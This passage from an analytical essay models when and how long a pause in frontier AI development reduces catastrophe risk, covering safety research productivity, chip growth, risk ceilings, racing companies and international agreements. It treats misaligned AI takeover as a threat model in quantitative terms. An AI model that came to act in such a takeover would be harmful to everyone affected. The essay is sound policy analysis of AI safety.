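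Neither change alone makes it worth waiting long to pause. With only more productive research, the best time to pause is still the beginning. With only fading knowledge, the best time is month 2.1, but waiting until then gains only 0.03 points. With both changes, the best time is month 9.2, when a pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 at the beginning.

So in these examples waiting gains at most about three points, while a government that waits too long can lose all the benefit and more. It may also have trouble telling how far the takeoff has gone. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, even more dangerous milestones may have passed. Unless there is strong evidence that research on early models won't carry over to later ones, a government that is unsure of the date should start the pause early.

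### What happens to computing power in the meantime

The calculations so far assume that the company has no more chips after the pause than before it, but it would probably keep buying them. If its computing power continues to double every six months, a pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk by 4.7 points even when safety research achieves nothing. The company resumes with more computing power and passes through the most dangerous levels faster, so it spends less time with each dangerous model. A pause that starts after month 12.8 still raises the risk.

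Those 4.7 points are unreliable because they appear only if each advance is equally dangerous whether the company makes it quickly or slowly. If sudden advances are more dangerous than gradual ones, the stored-up computing power could make the pause harmful. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that the collapse of an international agreement could leave large amounts of unused computing power available for a very fast takeoff.

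Because computing power keeps growing, a year's pause also delays capabilities by less than a year. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start moves the end of takeoff back by only 5.2 months. Lifland finds similar gaps between a measure's length and its effect. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors. Even if this wait applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A government that wants to delay capabilities by a year may therefore have to keep restrictions in place for much more than a year.

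### Keeping the risk below a limit and finishing on time

A regulator might want to promise both that the monthly risk will never exceed a fixed limit and that development will never fall more than a year behind schedule. The one-year figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but expects catching up to take longer because much of Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods.

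Whether the regulator can keep its promises on both risk and timing depends on how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the limit is a hazard of 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, having the final model in use would create a hazard 57 times as high. The company therefore needs its safety knowledge, S, to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If it put all its computing power into safety research, it would gain about 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity and need 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted year of delay. If research were less than 57% as productive as the fitted value (17.2/30), no policy could keep both promises.

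That minimum leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan also tests a plan that could work in practice. The company does only safety research for the first year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would succeed.

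At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers also get no service until takeoff ends in month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, a milder version with seven and a half months of safety research would reduce that loss to 4.1%, with the risk still about 8%. Better evidence about productivity would therefore greatly reduce customers' losses, even if it didn't change how much risk people would accept.

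A risk limit can increase total risk when research is unproductive. Gan simulates a company that slows down just enough to stay within the limit. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, with the full-speed risk held at 75%, the company falls 52 months behind schedule and its total risk rises by 20 points, because it spends so long with dangerous models. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lowers the risk by 15 points in the same conditions and keeps to the one-year delay. But at zero productivity, these minimums also raise the risk, by 5.4 points. The limit itself guarantees little, since a hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The successful plans have a lower risk only because they stay well below the limit most of the time.

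### Competitors who don't pause

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three companies into the same takeoff model. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk. If they had to agree on one speed that was best for all of them, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. When only one company adopts the slower speed, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit disappears. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in this model it doesn't slow the race.

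Competition between countries also limits how long a pause can last. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that the second-place country is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If only the leader pauses, the other country takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. A pause by both countries can last longer, but only while each could detect and respond to secret work by the other, which would reach the frontier faster as computing power grows. In Gan's example, which uses made-up but plausible monitoring costs, an agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months. If both countries also do verified safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

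Even the longest of these is much shorter than the four years it took to reduce the risk to 5% with the usual safety effort. A pause of under two years has to rely on more intensive research as well as time. These durations depend heavily on the assumed costs, but they suggest that the five-year pause in *AI 2040: Plan A* would need much cheaper or faster inspection than the example assumes.

### Why a year is worth ten times as much as in the two-date model

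A year's delay was worth 3.3 points with a 2037 alignment curve and a 2028 capability date, but it is worth 35 in Gan's fitted model. This is partly because partial progress counts in Gan's model, as it does in Bostrom's, so every month of research makes every later AI model safer.

But partial progress alone doesn't produce such a large number. The two models can be compared directly by asking which forecast of two dates would give the same results as Gan's. If we ignore the small hazard of waiting, the chance of avoiding catastrophe after a delay of d months is

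exp(−1.386 × e^(−0.086d)).

If we set this equal to the probability that alignment is at most d months late, we get a forecast of how late alignment will be. The forecast is a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the late side. Its median is eight months late and its standard deviation is 15 months. The chance that alignment is on time is 25%, and a year's delay raises that to 61%.

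So someone who accepts Gan's numbers values a year's delay exactly as if they thought alignment would probably miss the deadline by less than a year. That is a contested case, and a bell curve with the same mean and spread also gives the year a high value, about 30 points. The 2037 curve put alignment nine years late, with a spread of ten years. The two models differ mainly in how close to the deadline they place alignment.

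Research productivity explains more of the difference between Gan's model and the 2028 example than starting risk does. The 2028 example starts with a 97% chance of failure. If Gan's model started there and kept its fitted productivity, a year would still be worth about 26 points. The value would fall to 3.3 points only if each month of research removed about 2% of later hazard, less than a quarter of the 8.3% he assumes. With that weaker research and his original 75% risk, a year would be worth about 8 points.

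Anyone who thinks alignment will take decades would find the fitted productivity very high. It means the safety work done in an ordinary 18-month takeoff, with 5% of the company's computing power, cuts the danger of the final model by 79%, and another year cuts the remaining danger by 64%. This could be right if AI does most of the research, and Amodei's claim that today's models are an almost endless source of insight lends it some support. Lifland doubts it, even after allowing for companies' plans to automate safety research. If progress on weak models doesn't apply to strong ones, the fitted value is much too high.

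Another possible explanation, that Gan stops counting hazard once takeoff ends, matters less than it might seem. He assumes that a very capable AI still under human control could help to align its successors. When he instead lets the danger continue after takeoff, the benefit of a year's pause with extra safety research is 54 to 56 points, compared with 55 in the main version, because the extra knowledge also reduces the danger in the later period.

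The 75% starting risk is also near the top of the range of expert opinion. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites the forecasting team Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. If the pause cuts the total hazard in the same proportion in each case, it lowers a 25% risk to 10%, a 10% risk to 4% and a 5% risk to 2%. For a researcher who starts at 5%, the year's pause lowers the risk by about three percentage points, almost the same as for someone who believes the 2028 forecast and thinks catastrophe is 97% likely.
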